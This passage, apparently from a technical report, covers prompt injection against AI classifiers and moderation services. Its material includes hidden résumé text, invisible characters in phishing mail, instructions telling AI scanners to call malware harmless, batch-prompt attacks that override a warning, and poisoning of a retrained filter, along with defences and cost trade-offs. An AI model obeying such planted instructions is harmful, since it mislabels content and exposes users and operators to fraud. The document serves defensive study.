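VDA's flags were more often correct than HCD's, but it missed more injections. The two detectors together found an estimated 724 real injections, of which HCD caught 94% and VDA caught 77%.

HCD took an average of 1.35 seconds and $0.0001 per résumé, while VDA took 24.82 seconds and $0.0134. One can estimate from these averages and the hand-checked results how different combinations would have performed on the 62,029 résumés.

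| When the service flags a résumé | Flags | Real injections among them | Precision | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCD flags it | 793 | 683 | 86% | $6 |
| VDA flags it | 602 | 558 | 93% | $831 |
| Either flags it | 878 | 724 | 82% | $837 |
| HCD flags it and VDA then agrees | 517 | 517 | near 100% | $17 |

Running VDA on every résumé in addition to HCD would find 41 more injections, at about $20 each. Running it only on résumés that HCD has flagged would cost about $11 and remove nearly all the false alarms, but it would discard about 166 real injections. The second option might suit a service that rejects flagged applicants automatically. A service that sends flagged résumés to a recruiter could keep HCD's longer list and let the recruiter remove the false alarms.

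Like other cascades, HCD delays some inputs much more than others, which its average doesn't show. Its rules take about 1.1 seconds, and nearly 90% of résumés finish within two seconds. If the 2% that go on to GPT-5 account for the rest of the average, each takes about 12 seconds more. This delay hardly matters for overnight screening, but users of a messaging service would notice it.

### How firm the 1% is

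Zhang and colleagues call their prevalence estimate a conservative lower bound because HCD must miss some injections. But HCD also flags some résumés wrongly. If its precision of 86.1% holds for both collections, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged résumés contain real injections, or 0.9% of all résumés in the collections.

The number of missed injections is much less certain. The researchers found none in 100 résumés that both detectors had passed, but this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Among 61,151 résumés, that rate would mean about 1,800 missed injections, more than twice as many as the detectors found. The real prevalence among these résumés could be from just over 1% to about 4%. Checking a thousand passed résumés instead of a hundred would have narrowed the range considerably, although Zhang and colleagues note that this is slow because a reviewer has to compare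 the whole text with the page.

In the applicant-tracking collection, HCD flagged 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés in each half-year from 2019 to 2023. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Both collections show a decline from 2024 to the end of 2025, although the paper's abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. The estimated number of injected résumés in the applicant-matching product still grew, because applications increased faster than the rate fell.

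Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of being caught caused the decline, but they did not test either explanation. The early figures show that applicants were hiding skill lists before language models were used for screening. Applicants in 2019 were presumably trying to influence keyword searches, and by late 2025 the rate had returned to its 2019 level. Most of the 1% may therefore be an old trick that now also reaches language models.

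### General injection detectors on the same résumés

The researchers also tested three existing detectors on 10,000 résumés used for applicant matching, 100 of which contained injections. The sanitisation experiments used PromptArmor to delete injected text, but in this test it only had to detect it. PromptGuard is Meta's small classifier trained on examples of attacks. DataSentinel trains a language model to be more easily swayed by injected instructions, then uses that tendency to detect them. The false-alarm figures below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

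| Detector | Injections found (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Precision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 | 58.3% | 0.79 s |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 | 45.5% | 0.03 s |
| DataSentinel | 87 | More than 9,000 | 0.9% | 1.14 s |

DataSentinel had a recall of 87% because it flagged nearly every résumé. Only 1% of the résumés contained injections, so flagging them at random would give a precision of 1%. DataSentinel's precision was slightly lower than that, so its flags provided no useful information about these résumés.

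PromptArmor and PromptGuard raised very few false alarms but missed almost all the injections. The miss rate may overstate their failure. If the 100 injections had the same mix as the rest of the collection, only nine or ten contained commands, and PromptArmor's seven detections could include most of those. The rest would be data injections, which can look just like honest evidence in the extracted text.

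The choice of test cases favours the researchers' own detectors. Every injected résumé was one that both HCD and VDA had flagged, and every harmless one came from the group that both had passed. HCD and VDA would therefore score perfectly, so the test can't be used to rank them against the other three. The test also leaves out the hardest cases, which are the résumés on which HCD and VDA disagreed. If a general detector had found an injection that both of them missed, the test would have counted it as a false alarm.

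The low recall is not just a result of the selection. Reviewers confirmed that the 100 injections were real, and two of the three detectors missed at least 93 of them. Comparing the page with the extracted text therefore helps an operator who screens résumés much more than searching the extracted text for suspicious wording. HCD makes this comparison without a language model for 98% of résumés.

The comparison cannot catch an applicant who lies in ordinary black type, because the text's appearance matches its content. It also works only where the two can differ, as in a PDF, a web page or a formatted email. It cannot be used on a security log, which has no separate visible version.

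### Invisible characters in phishing email

Email has such a visible version, and Microsoft (2026) describes a case in which the mismatch meant something unexpected. To find hidden instructions to AI assistants, its researchers wrote a rule for Microsoft's email filter, Defender for Office 365. The rule looked for a rarely used block of characters that people can't see but a language model can decode as text.

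The rule's first version kept catching harmless messages that contained the flag emojis for England, Scotland or Wales. Each of those emojis consists of an ordinary black flag followed by invisible characters that identify the country. After the researchers excluded these emojis, most of the remaining hits came from security products, mailbox providers and people testing the technique.

On 8 February 2026 the rule matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and the daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. About 96% of the matches came from senders whose domain names suggested business loans. The volume fell to almost nothing every weekend, and the heavy use of the characters ended after 15 May.

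When the researchers examined a sample of the messages, they found no instructions to an AI system. The senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding". A person still saw the normal word, but a filter searching for it would miss it, and a language model might split it into unfamiliar tokens. Reporting the rule's hits as prompt injections would have mislabelled millions of attempts to hide keywords.

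The trick probably achieved little against Microsoft. More than 99% of the messages triggered checks that did not depend on detecting the characters, such as sender and link reputation, authentication and other classifiers. Defender can also take a picture of a message and read the words from it, much as VDA reads the pages of a résumé. But on a day with two million messages, up to 20,000 could get past those checks. Microsoft does not report how many messages reached an inbox or how many people lost money.

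The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing platform whose good reputation can make their mail look more trustworthy. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system gives a message the same verdict with or without the invisible characters, and treats heavy use of them as suspicious. This would make its verdicts consistent, but not necessarily accurate. The broader campaign began before the senders adopted the characters and continued after they stopped using them, so they evidently had other ways to get their mail sent.

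Following Microsoft's advice to remove invisible characters can also remove evidence, as the flags show. A sanitiser that deletes every character in the block turns all three flags into the same black flag. This makes no difference for a loan scam, but a moderator judging abuse between football supporters might need to know which country the sender meant. An operator can avoid the loss by leaving valid flag sequences alone, as Microsoft's corrected rule does.

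### From a detection to a quarantined message

Microsoft has since turned its search for injections into a product. Microsoft (2026) announced in a July notice to administrators that Defender would label any email it identified as prompt injection "High Confidence Phish". Defender quarantines high-confidence cases automatically, and the feature is on by default for eligible customers.

This treats the detector's flag as if it were the label. Doing so makes sense for a company whose employees use AI assistants, because a quarantined message never reaches the assistant. But the system also quarantines legitimate messages that the detector flags by mistake, such as a security newsletter that quotes an injected command. Administrators can report false positives to Microsoft and make exceptions for their own organisation, but the notice does not include a false-positive rate.

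Touil (2026), in *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks*, reports Microsoft's statement that Defender caught almost 10,000 attempts in four weeks, or about 360 a day across the messages the feature examined. The total number of messages is missing, so an operator can't calculate a base rate. There is also no manual check like the one at hireEZ to show how many detections were correct.

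The figure suggests that injections are rare compared with older tricks. On its busiest day, the loan campaign sent more than 200 messages with invisible characters for every injection attempt Defender caught in four weeks. The counts come from different months and different detection rules, so the ratio is only rough, but injections would have to be very heavily undercounted to be the more common problem.

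### Hidden newsletters and a lack of known victims

Sublime Security, another email security company, looks for prompt injections meant to get phishing past a classifier. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report that almost all the prompt injection Sublime sees in real email is an attempt to get a harmless verdict from AI security tools. Classifiers, and not only assistants, are therefore a main target of this kind of attack.

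Many of these emails use data injection. In one example, Sublime Security found that the sender had copied text from a real newsletter, presumably because spam filters had let the newsletter through before. According to the company, whether this works depends on how much harmless text there is and how weak the other signs of phishing are. Its own system flagged the email for imitating a brand, using urgent language, containing suspicious links and coming from a first-time sender.

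None of those four clues depends on recognising the padding. This fits the laboratory results, in which attacks succeeded most often when the correct answer had only a small lead. It also suggests that a service with several independent sources of evidence can withstand an injection that its detector misses.

Luke Wescott, who works on threat detection at Sublime, told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen distinct cases of hidden padding in one week, and said of the tactic, "We did not see it work." This is useful evidence that the padding does not reliably defeat Sublime's product. It is weaker evidence about other products, because a company mainly sees its own customers' email and its researchers are most likely to study messages already flagged as suspicious.

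A case from Barracuda shows how the other evidence can fail too. Mascellino describes a phishing email, analysed by the company in October 2026, that contained both an ordinary lure for the reader and a hidden instruction for AI assistants. It came from a public-sector domain, had a trusted spam score and appeared to come from the recipient's own mailbox. These features helped it get past filters that rely on the sender's reputation. The email also gave the reader a password to open its attachment, and password protection can stop a security scanner from looking inside.

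A classifier that received this email would have had little evidence to weigh against the hidden instruction. Stripping hidden text would remove the instruction but add no evidence about the attachment, so the service would still need to decide how to treat files it can't open. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was or whether the instruction changed any assistant's behaviour.

### Injections in code, and models that can act

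Some attackers also write instructions to the programs that check software. In June 2025, the security company Check Point found malware containing text that instructed AI security tools to report no malware, according to IT Brew. The script that led to Cloudflare's experiment in March 2026 contained a much longer version of the same instruction.

SC Media reports a 2025 phishing campaign that targeted two kinds of classifier in turn. StrongestLayer, the security company that analysed the campaign, named it Chameleon's Trap. The email contained hidden instructions for an AI scanner to label it harmless, and a file downloaded later in the attack contained a similar injection. If an operator checks emails with one language model and files with another, and both respond to the same kind of injection, they will tend to miss the same attacks. The combined protection will then be weaker than the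 models' separate error rates suggest.

In all these cases the attacker wants a wrong label. The harm can be greater when the model does more than classify text. Barracuda describes an invoice email with hidden instructions for a summarising assistant to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then send money to the attacker. In another Barracuda example, altered documentation on a website could lead a coding assistant to add password-stealing code to a program.

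A classifier that can only answer "allowed" or "violation" cannot edit records or run code, even if it follows an injected instruction completely. If the operator also lets it do those things while it sorts incoming text, the sender of a single message may be able to make it do them. The danger then depends on the model's permissions as well as its accuracy, which is why operators limit the tools that a model reading untrusted text can use.

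### The missing successes

No source here reports how many labels injections changed in a working service. Zhang and colleagues had no hiring decisions to compare, and they chose not to test injections on live systems because that might have harmed applicants. The email companies publish what they caught. An email that got past both the classifier and the injection detector would look to them like any other delivered message, unless the recipient reported it.

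A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 1,000 messages contain injections and 300 of them fool the classifier. The company later discovers 80% of the failed attempts but only 10% of the successful ones, which attract less suspicion.

| | Actual number | Number in the company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 700 | 560 |
| Successful attempts | 300 | 30 |
| Success rate | 30% | 5% |

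The company's analysts could report their records honestly and still put the success rate at a sixth of its true value. If they discovered even fewer of the successful messages, they might truthfully say they had never seen the tactic work.

HCD identifies the hidden words as well as the résumé that contains them, so a hiring service could test whether the words work by scoring each flagged résumé twice, with and without them, outside any real hiring decision. The hidden words succeed if the résumé passes only when they are included. Repeating each score a few times would show how much of the difference is ordinary variation in the model's answers.

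That test covers only the injections that the detector found. To estimate how many it missed, people would have to review a random sample of the texts that the service passed, checking both the visible page and the extracted text. If one passed text in 1,000 contains an injection, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewers would still miss an invented qualification on the visible page, which only a check with the school or former employer could reveal.

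## Choosing protections for a service with many customers

Once a service has estimated how many injections reach it, it must decide which protections to run for which customers. The customers of a shared service, called tenants, use the same model and servers, which costs less than running a copy for each.

When customers share a service, whether a text can be trusted depends on which customer the model is working for. A forum's policy is trusted when the model labels that forum's posts, but it is an outsider's text when the model works for a bank on the same service. Some customers may be hostile, because an attacker can open an account as easily as a forum can.

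### How one tenant's text can reach another

If the service puts two customers' policies or messages into one prompt, either customer's text can change the other's labels. If the model also writes explanations, the ones shown to one customer can include the other's private text.

Shared examples carry a similar risk. If a service collects borderline examples for its policies from all its tenants' traffic, each example places an outsider's words among the operator's instructions whenever the model classifies any tenant's message. It might also reveal somebody's private correspondence. Staff can avoid both problems by inventing the examples, though this takes time and the results may be less realistic.

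Shared thresholds can fail without any injection. Suppose reviewers can read 1,000 messages a day, and the service sends them the 1,000 highest-scoring messages across all tenants. A campaign that sends 900 high-scoring messages to one tenant leaves room for only 100 from everyone else, so messages that reviewers would have read the day before now go through. A separate review quota for each tenant prevents this. A shared threshold also lets attackers open a cheap account, try messages until one passes, and then send that message to a bank that uses the same model and threshold.

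Tenants also compete for capacity. In the earlier queueing example, the service fell behind when the share of messages needing a slow check doubled. A flood aimed at one tenant could cause that doubling and delay every tenant's messages. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that uncontrolled consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in the latest list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. OWASP advises limiting the requests that any one source can make. A shared service needs limits per tenant as well as per sender, because an attacker can use thousands of senders. If each tenant can occupy at most 10 of the 40 places for slow checks when others are waiting, a flood mostly delays the tenant it targets.

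### Several texts in one prompt

Operators can save money with batch prompting, which means putting several texts into one prompt and asking for a list of answers. In Islam and colleagues' timings, a batch was instead a set of separate prompts that a GPU processed side by side, so no text could influence another's answer.

Putting several messages in one prompt saves tokens because the model reads their shared instructions only once. If a policy has 2,000 tokens and a message has 200, the model reads 2,200 tokens to label one message alone. With five messages under the same policy, it reads 3,000 tokens, or 600 per message, a reduction of 73%. Five messages from tenants with five different policies need 11,000 tokens, still 2,200 each, so mixing tenants in a prompt saves almost nothing and adds risk.

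Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, measured the risk with batches of five queries, using mathematics problems and reading-comprehension questions. They added an instruction to one query that told the model to change all its answers. Some instructions told the model to add content such as an advertisement or a link, and others told it to alter its reasoning or final answer. The benchmark had 150 instructions and 8,000 batches. The table shows the average share of queries on which the attack succeeded. The warning told the model to treat each query independently, and in the last column the attacker also told the model to ignore the warning.

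| Model | No protection | Warning in the prompt | Warning, with an attack on the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 46.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.2% | 52.8% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8% | 55.4% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.0% | 49.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller test) | 96.8% | 85.7% | 91.5% |

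The warning nearly solved the problem for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for any other model. When the instructions targeted the reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 92.0% to 24.6%. Larger batches offered little protection, since the attack succeeded about as often, or slightly less often, with ten queries. The models also never reported a problem with a batch, so an operator would have had no sign of the attack.

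In moderation, output validation would reject an answer with an added link but would still accept a changed label.

Yue and Yao also trained a probe to recognise attacked batches. On two small models, it classified 94% to 98% of batches correctly when it had seen the attack wording in training, and about 92% to 93% when the wording was new. They suggest that a service could process the queries in flagged batches one at a time. Suppose one message in 1,000 is hostile and the probe is right 95% of the time on both kinds of batch. It would flag about 5.5% of batches of five, and more than nine in ten of those flags would be wrong. These false alarms do little harm, because the service loses only the saving from batching those messages. The 5% of hostile batches that the probe misses are a bigger problem, since each puts four other messages at risk.

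Newer models have a different weakness with batches. *Safety in Batches* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 harmful questions that three commercial models refused every time they were asked alone. When each question was mixed with a few harmless ones, GPT-5.3-Chat gave harmful answers in 52% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 53% and Claude 4.6 Sonnet in 66%. Training on batches greatly reduced the problem. In open models, the internal signs of harm stayed strong at the harmful question but got weaker at the end of the prompt as the batch grew.

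If labelling works the same way, harmless messages could make a violation in the same batch harder to recognise, even when no message contains an injection. This is only a possibility, because Kim and colleagues tested answers to questions, not labels. Their results also don't show how well current models would resist the instructions that Yue and Yao used.

Some tasks, such as ranking job applicants, seem to require several texts in one prompt. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025) warns that comparing documents this way allows attacks that single-document tasks do not. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) examines attacks in which text inside one document makes the model rank that document above the rest. The applicants may all belong to one tenant, in which case keeping tenants apart would not protect applicants from each other.

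### A filter that learns from every tenant

When tenants share a filter, training it on an attack against one tenant can help protect the others. In a process called Rapid Response, a service collects attacks that got past its filter, has a language model write variations on them, and retrains the filter on the results. According to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's safeguards use this process. The paper tests whether an attacker could misuse it, with Meta's Llama Guard 4 as the filter.

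The attacker in this study could submit attacks for the service to learn from but could not change the harmless training examples or the labels. A model wrote variations of each submitted attack to use as training examples, and text in the submissions manipulated it into writing examples that taught the filter a false pattern. These examples made up at most 1% of the 6,000 in the training set. Because the model wrote multiple variations of each submission, 18 submissions were enough.

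The damage was often narrow. One poisoned filter flagged every harmless question formatted as a web page, but fewer than 0.3% of the same questions in four other formats. Another flagged 95% of harmless queries that mentioned ChatGPT. When the researchers targeted five academic subjects in turn, the filters flagged an average of 77.8% of harmless questions on the target subject and 4.7% of those on other subjects. The researchers also made filters miss up to 96% of harmful texts that contained a feature chosen by the attacker.

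Suppose only one tenant sends text formatted as web pages, and that tenant accounts for 0.5% of the service's traffic. A filter like the first one would flag everything the tenant sends, but the service's overall false positive rate would rise by less than one percentage point. An operator who watches only the overall rate could easily miss this.

Testing each update on a few harmless texts from every tenant would reveal damage this severe. If the new filter flags 90% of a tenant's harmless texts, the chance that five random ones all pass is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The test works less well for a narrower target, such as a single company's name, because a small sample may not contain it. It also does not help with harmful texts that the filter misses, because the operator does not know which feature to test.

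A limit on how much each tenant can contribute to an update makes both kinds of poisoning harder. If the service accepts at most five attacks from any tenant, an attacker who needs 18 must control four accounts. The limit also slows honest learning when a new kind of attack hits only one tenant. Meanwhile, the service could send reviewers the messages that resemble the new attack, without changing automatic blocking.

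### Isolating the model that reads the message

OWASP (2026) drew on hundreds of security experts for its list of risks, which again ranks prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises designers to assume attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* also recommends human approval for high-risk actions and regular simulated attacks.

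David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly prefers fixed rules outside the model to attempts to keep malicious text away from it. He also passes on a principle from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model that reads a stranger's email should therefore have access only to what the stranger could use directly.

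This guidance is more useful for designing a system than for estimating how often attacks happen. Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop it and so prevent many incidents. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare.

The table applies the guidance to moderation and adds three designs that protect the label itself.

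| Design | What it protects | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text per call | Labels on other messages | Reading the policy again each time | A wrong label on the hostile message |
| No tools or other tenants' data in the prompt | Accounts, payments and private data | Separate software for looking up facts | A wrong label |
| A validated set of labels | Programs that use the answer | No free-text explanation in the main output | A permitted but wrong label |
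| Separate readings of raw and cleaned text | Labels that an injection or a deletion would change | A second call and reviewers' time | Manipulation that survives cleaning |
| Evidence the author cannot write | Labels on messages with deceptive wording | Lookups, upkeep and errors on new senders | Attacks from hijacked accounts |
| Strictness set per tenant | Tenants with unusual text or high losses | Test data for each tenant | Messages that receive a confident wrong score |

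*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of how much the second design can guarantee. The proof compares an AI agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks only what the reference agent would also leak.

Suppose an agent looks up a customer's account number and then reads an email containing an injection. If it can still fetch web pages, the injection can make it send the number to the attacker as part of a web address. Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure if the system permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use, no later than the first untrusted read. If the system withdraws the tools after the email has arrived, the injection may use them first. The proof assumes that each injection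 triggers a single call and that secrets do not affect when the model obeys. It covers an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing.

An agent that needs to send a reply after reading an email would lose that ability. A moderation model would lose nothing comparable, because it needs no tools to return a label. However, the theorem covers only leaks, not harmful behaviour that reveals no information, so it does not guarantee that the label is correct. In one design that Dongol analyses, a model without tools reads the untrusted text and answers questions about it, so an injection can only corrupt an answer, which for a classifier is the label.

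Removing other tenants' data from the prompt matters even if the model can return only two labels. A sender can often tell whether a message went through, so each message can give them one yes-or-no answer. In principle, 20 such answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities. If the private data is not in the prompt, the answers reveal nothing about it.

### Published patterns for combining the answers

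*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to separate untrusted text from a system's decisions. The one closest to moderation is map-reduce, in which a separate model call reads each document and returns a tightly restricted output, such as a number or a yes or no. Ordinary software can then combine the results without reading the documents.

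Their résumé example compares several designs. If one model receives every résumé and writes the ranking, it can answer almost any question a recruiter asks, but an applicant's injection can promote that applicant or discredit others. If separate calls score each résumé against fixed criteria, an injection can raise only the score of the résumé that contains it. That may still move other applicants down the ranking, but it cannot change how the model reads their résumés.

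Recruiters may want a written comparison of the best candidates, which separate scores don't provide. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a model which never sees the résumés could write a template with blanks for details such as the difference in two candidates' years of experience. Separate model calls would extract the years from each résumé, and ordinary software would fill in the blanks. Injected commands couldn't alter the template, but an applicant could still invent years of experience.

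An injection can influence any free text that the model writes, including its explanation of a moderation label, so a service should not pass that explanation to another model as trusted text. Reviewers should see the original message beside the explanation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so human review becomes less reliable if the service uses it too often.

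### Reading the message twice

Isolation limits the damage from a wrong label but does not prevent one. To protect the label, a service can classify the raw text and the cleaned text in separate calls, then send the text to a reviewer if the labels differ. The table shows what might happen with a model that follows injected text.

| Message | Raw text | Cleaned text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam with a sentence asking for approval | Allowed | Violation | Review |
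| Complaint that quotes a driver's threat | Violation | Allowed | Review |
| Scam with a false pretext that cleaning leaves in place | Allowed | Allowed | Missed |
| Ordinary delivery notice | Allowed | Allowed | Delivered |

Each reading can reveal the other's error, but the design fails when both give the same wrong answer.

The second call is needed only when the sanitiser changes a message. Suppose it changes 5% of messages, and the two classifications disagree on a tenth of those. Model calls then rise by 5%, and reviewers receive 500 of every 100,000 messages, which takes them about 17 hours at two minutes each. An attacker could try to overload the reviewers by provoking disagreements, which is another reason for a quota per tenant. None of the studies discussed so far measures how well this design works in moderation.

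When both readings fail, it can help to use evidence that the sender does not write, such as when a linked web address was registered or whether the two parties have corresponded before. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should act on the strongest of this evidence, because injected text in the same prompt might persuade the model to disregard it. For example, the software could hold any message that links to a week-old web address and asks for card details, whatever label the model gives.

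A shared service can also gather evidence that no single tenant has. If the same new link reaches 40 unrelated tenants within an hour, the pattern is suspicious even if each message looks ordinary. OWASP's *2. Input threats* recommends logging and correlating inputs, outputs and use to find such patterns. David C adds that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so failed ones can give an early warning. The service can compare records of links and timing across tenants without showing any tenant another's messages.

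### When a layer is worth its cost

A layer is any protection that a service could add to those it already has. Whether a tenant should pay for one depends on five quantities besides the running cost:

- p is the share of the tenant's texts that somebody has manipulated.
- Δm is how much the layer reduces the share of manipulated texts that get the wrong label.
- L is the average loss from each of those wrong labels.
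- Δf is how much the layer raises the share of other texts that the service wrongly blocks.
- F is the average cost of each wrongly blocked text.

The running cost per text is c. For an average text, the layer prevents a wrong label on a manipulated text with probability p·Δm, and each one prevented saves L. It wrongly blocks an additional text with probability (1 − p)·Δf, and each of those costs F. The tenant pays c every time. The layer is therefore worth adding when

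p·Δm·L > (1 − p)·Δf·F + c

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose one text in 1,000 is manipulated, so p = 0.001. The layer prevents 30 wrong labels per 100 manipulated texts, so Δm = 0.3, and it wrongly blocks an additional 0.5% of other texts, so Δf = 0.005. Each wrong block costs $0.20, and running the layer costs $0.0002 per text.

| | Forum | Payments inbox |
|---|---|---|
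| Loss per miss (L) | $2 | $500 |
| Saving per text | $0.0006 | $0.15 |
| Cost per text | $0.0012 | $0.0012 |
| Net result per million texts | About −$600 | About +$149,000 |

With these figures, the layer is worth its cost to any tenant that loses more than about $4 per miss. Wrong blocks account for $0.0010 of the $0.0012 cost. If the layer cost half as much to run, the forum would still lose money on it. If the layer wrongly blocked only 0.1% of other texts, the cost would fall to $0.0004 and the forum would gain.

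Blocking a legitimate invoice might also cost the payments inbox more than $0.20. The layer is still worthwhile there until each wrong block costs about $30, so a tenant should estimate F as carefully as L.

For sanitisers, the rule needs another term, because deletion can also hide ordinary violations from the classifier. Let Δu be the rise in the share of unmanipulated texts that are missed violations. If each of these also costs L, the rule becomes

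p·Δm·L > (1 − p)·(Δf·F + Δu·L) + c

For the payments inbox, the entire gain disappears if Δu reaches 0.0003, or three more missed scams in every 10,000 unmanipulated texts. A test on a few hundred messages could not detect an effect that small. A tenant with high losses therefore has a strong reason to keep the raw text available, even if cleaning stops many injections.

The value of a layer also depends on the layers already in place. Suppose 40% of manipulated texts fool the classifier and a filter reduces this to 10%, so Δm is 0.3. A second filter that stops three quarters of the remaining attacks reduces 10% to 2.5%, so its Δm is 0.075. If one text in 1,000 is manipulated and a tenant loses $10 per miss, the first filter saves $0.003 per text and the second saves $0.00075. If each filter costs $0.0012 per text, only the first is worth having. The second would save even less if the two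 filters tended to miss the same attacks.

Limits on what a label can trigger work differently, because they reduce L instead of the number of wrong labels. Suppose the payments inbox has no filter yet, and requiring a phone call before any change to a supplier's bank details cuts the loss per miss from $500 to $50. With 40% of manipulated texts succeeding, this saves

0.001 × 0.4 × $450 = $0.18 per text

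before the cost of the calls. That is more than the filter saves, and it does not require anyone to recognise an injection. Once the rule is in place, the filter saves only $0.015 per text, which is still well above its cost of $0.0012.

Small tenants will struggle to estimate the terms. The layer would break even for the forum at p = 0.002, but a sample of 1,000 posts would contain on average two manipulated posts at that rate and one at the assumed rate, which is too small a difference to measure. A service can pool data from similar tenants and offer a few tested levels of strictness, but a tenant with unusual text, such as a cybersecurity forum, would still need its own tests.

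### Harm to other tenants and adaptive attackers

The forum's calculation leaves out what its misses cost everyone else. An attacker who finds wording that passes at the forum can reuse it against the bank, and a scam that takes over a forum member's account can spread from there. If E is the average harm to other tenants from each miss, the service as a whole should compare

p·Δm·(L + E) > (1 − p)·Δf·F + c

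With E = $3, the saving rises from $0.0006 to $0.0015 per text, which exceeds the $0.0012 cost. The layer is then worthwhile for the service but not for the forum, so the service could require it or cover the forum's net cost of about $0.0006 per text. If a miss harms nobody outside the forum, the service has no such reason to intervene.

Attackers can also reduce Δm over time. Dongol cites research in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that attackers have succeeded without much additional effort. Even with E = $3, the forum's layer stops being worthwhile if Δm falls from 0.30 to below 0.24. The payments inbox's layer, with the original loss of $500, stays worthwhile until Δm falls to about 0.0024. The service should therefore first retest the layers whose savings barely exceed their costs.

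The value of p can change in the other direction. If a filter discourages attackers, a tenant may see few manipulated texts and conclude that it no longer needs the filter. Removing it could bring the attackers back. A service can test a configuration without the filter on copies of recent messages, without acting on the labels, but the test would not show how attackers would respond to a real change.

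The rule also works poorly when a single miss could be ruinous, because an average loss doesn't show how bad the worst case could be. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. For a payments inbox, this could mean letting the model sort messages but never authorise a transfer.

### A common minimum with choice above it

The strongest argument for requiring some protections for every tenant is that one tenant's weak protection can harm the others. Attackers can practise on tenants that accept weak protection to save money, and those tenants have no financial reason to strengthen it. Many tenants also lack the data to judge the risk. With a shared requirement, they don't each have to work it out, and the service can test one configuration thoroughly.

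Giving every customer the same filters would cause its own problems. A detector that works well for a shoe shop could make the service useless to a cybersecurity forum, and a sanitiser that suits a spam policy could stop a harassment policy from working. An attacker who gets past the filters for one customer can also get past them for all the others.

These arguments support giving every tenant a minimum set of protections that leave the message intact and do not bias its label. The service would keep tenants' texts in separate calls, withhold tools and other tenants' data from the classifier, validate labels, limit each tenant's use of shared capacity, and test filter updates on every tenant's traffic. These measures cost money but cause few false positives. Tenants could then choose their own sanitisers, detectors, thresholds and amount of human review.

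The service may need to make exceptions for attacks that spread between tenants. For example, if reviewers confirm that a link is malicious, the service could block it for every tenant, because few have a legitimate reason to deliver it. A security company that collects such links for research could ask for an exemption and receive them in a form that its staff cannot open by accident.

Batches within a single tenant are a harder case. A shop that classifies its own product reviews in batches may reasonably accept some interference between them in return for a lower bill. An employer that puts five job applications in one prompt also saves money, but the applicants bear much of the risk and have no say. The service should require separate calls for applications too, even though batching them would not harm other tenants.
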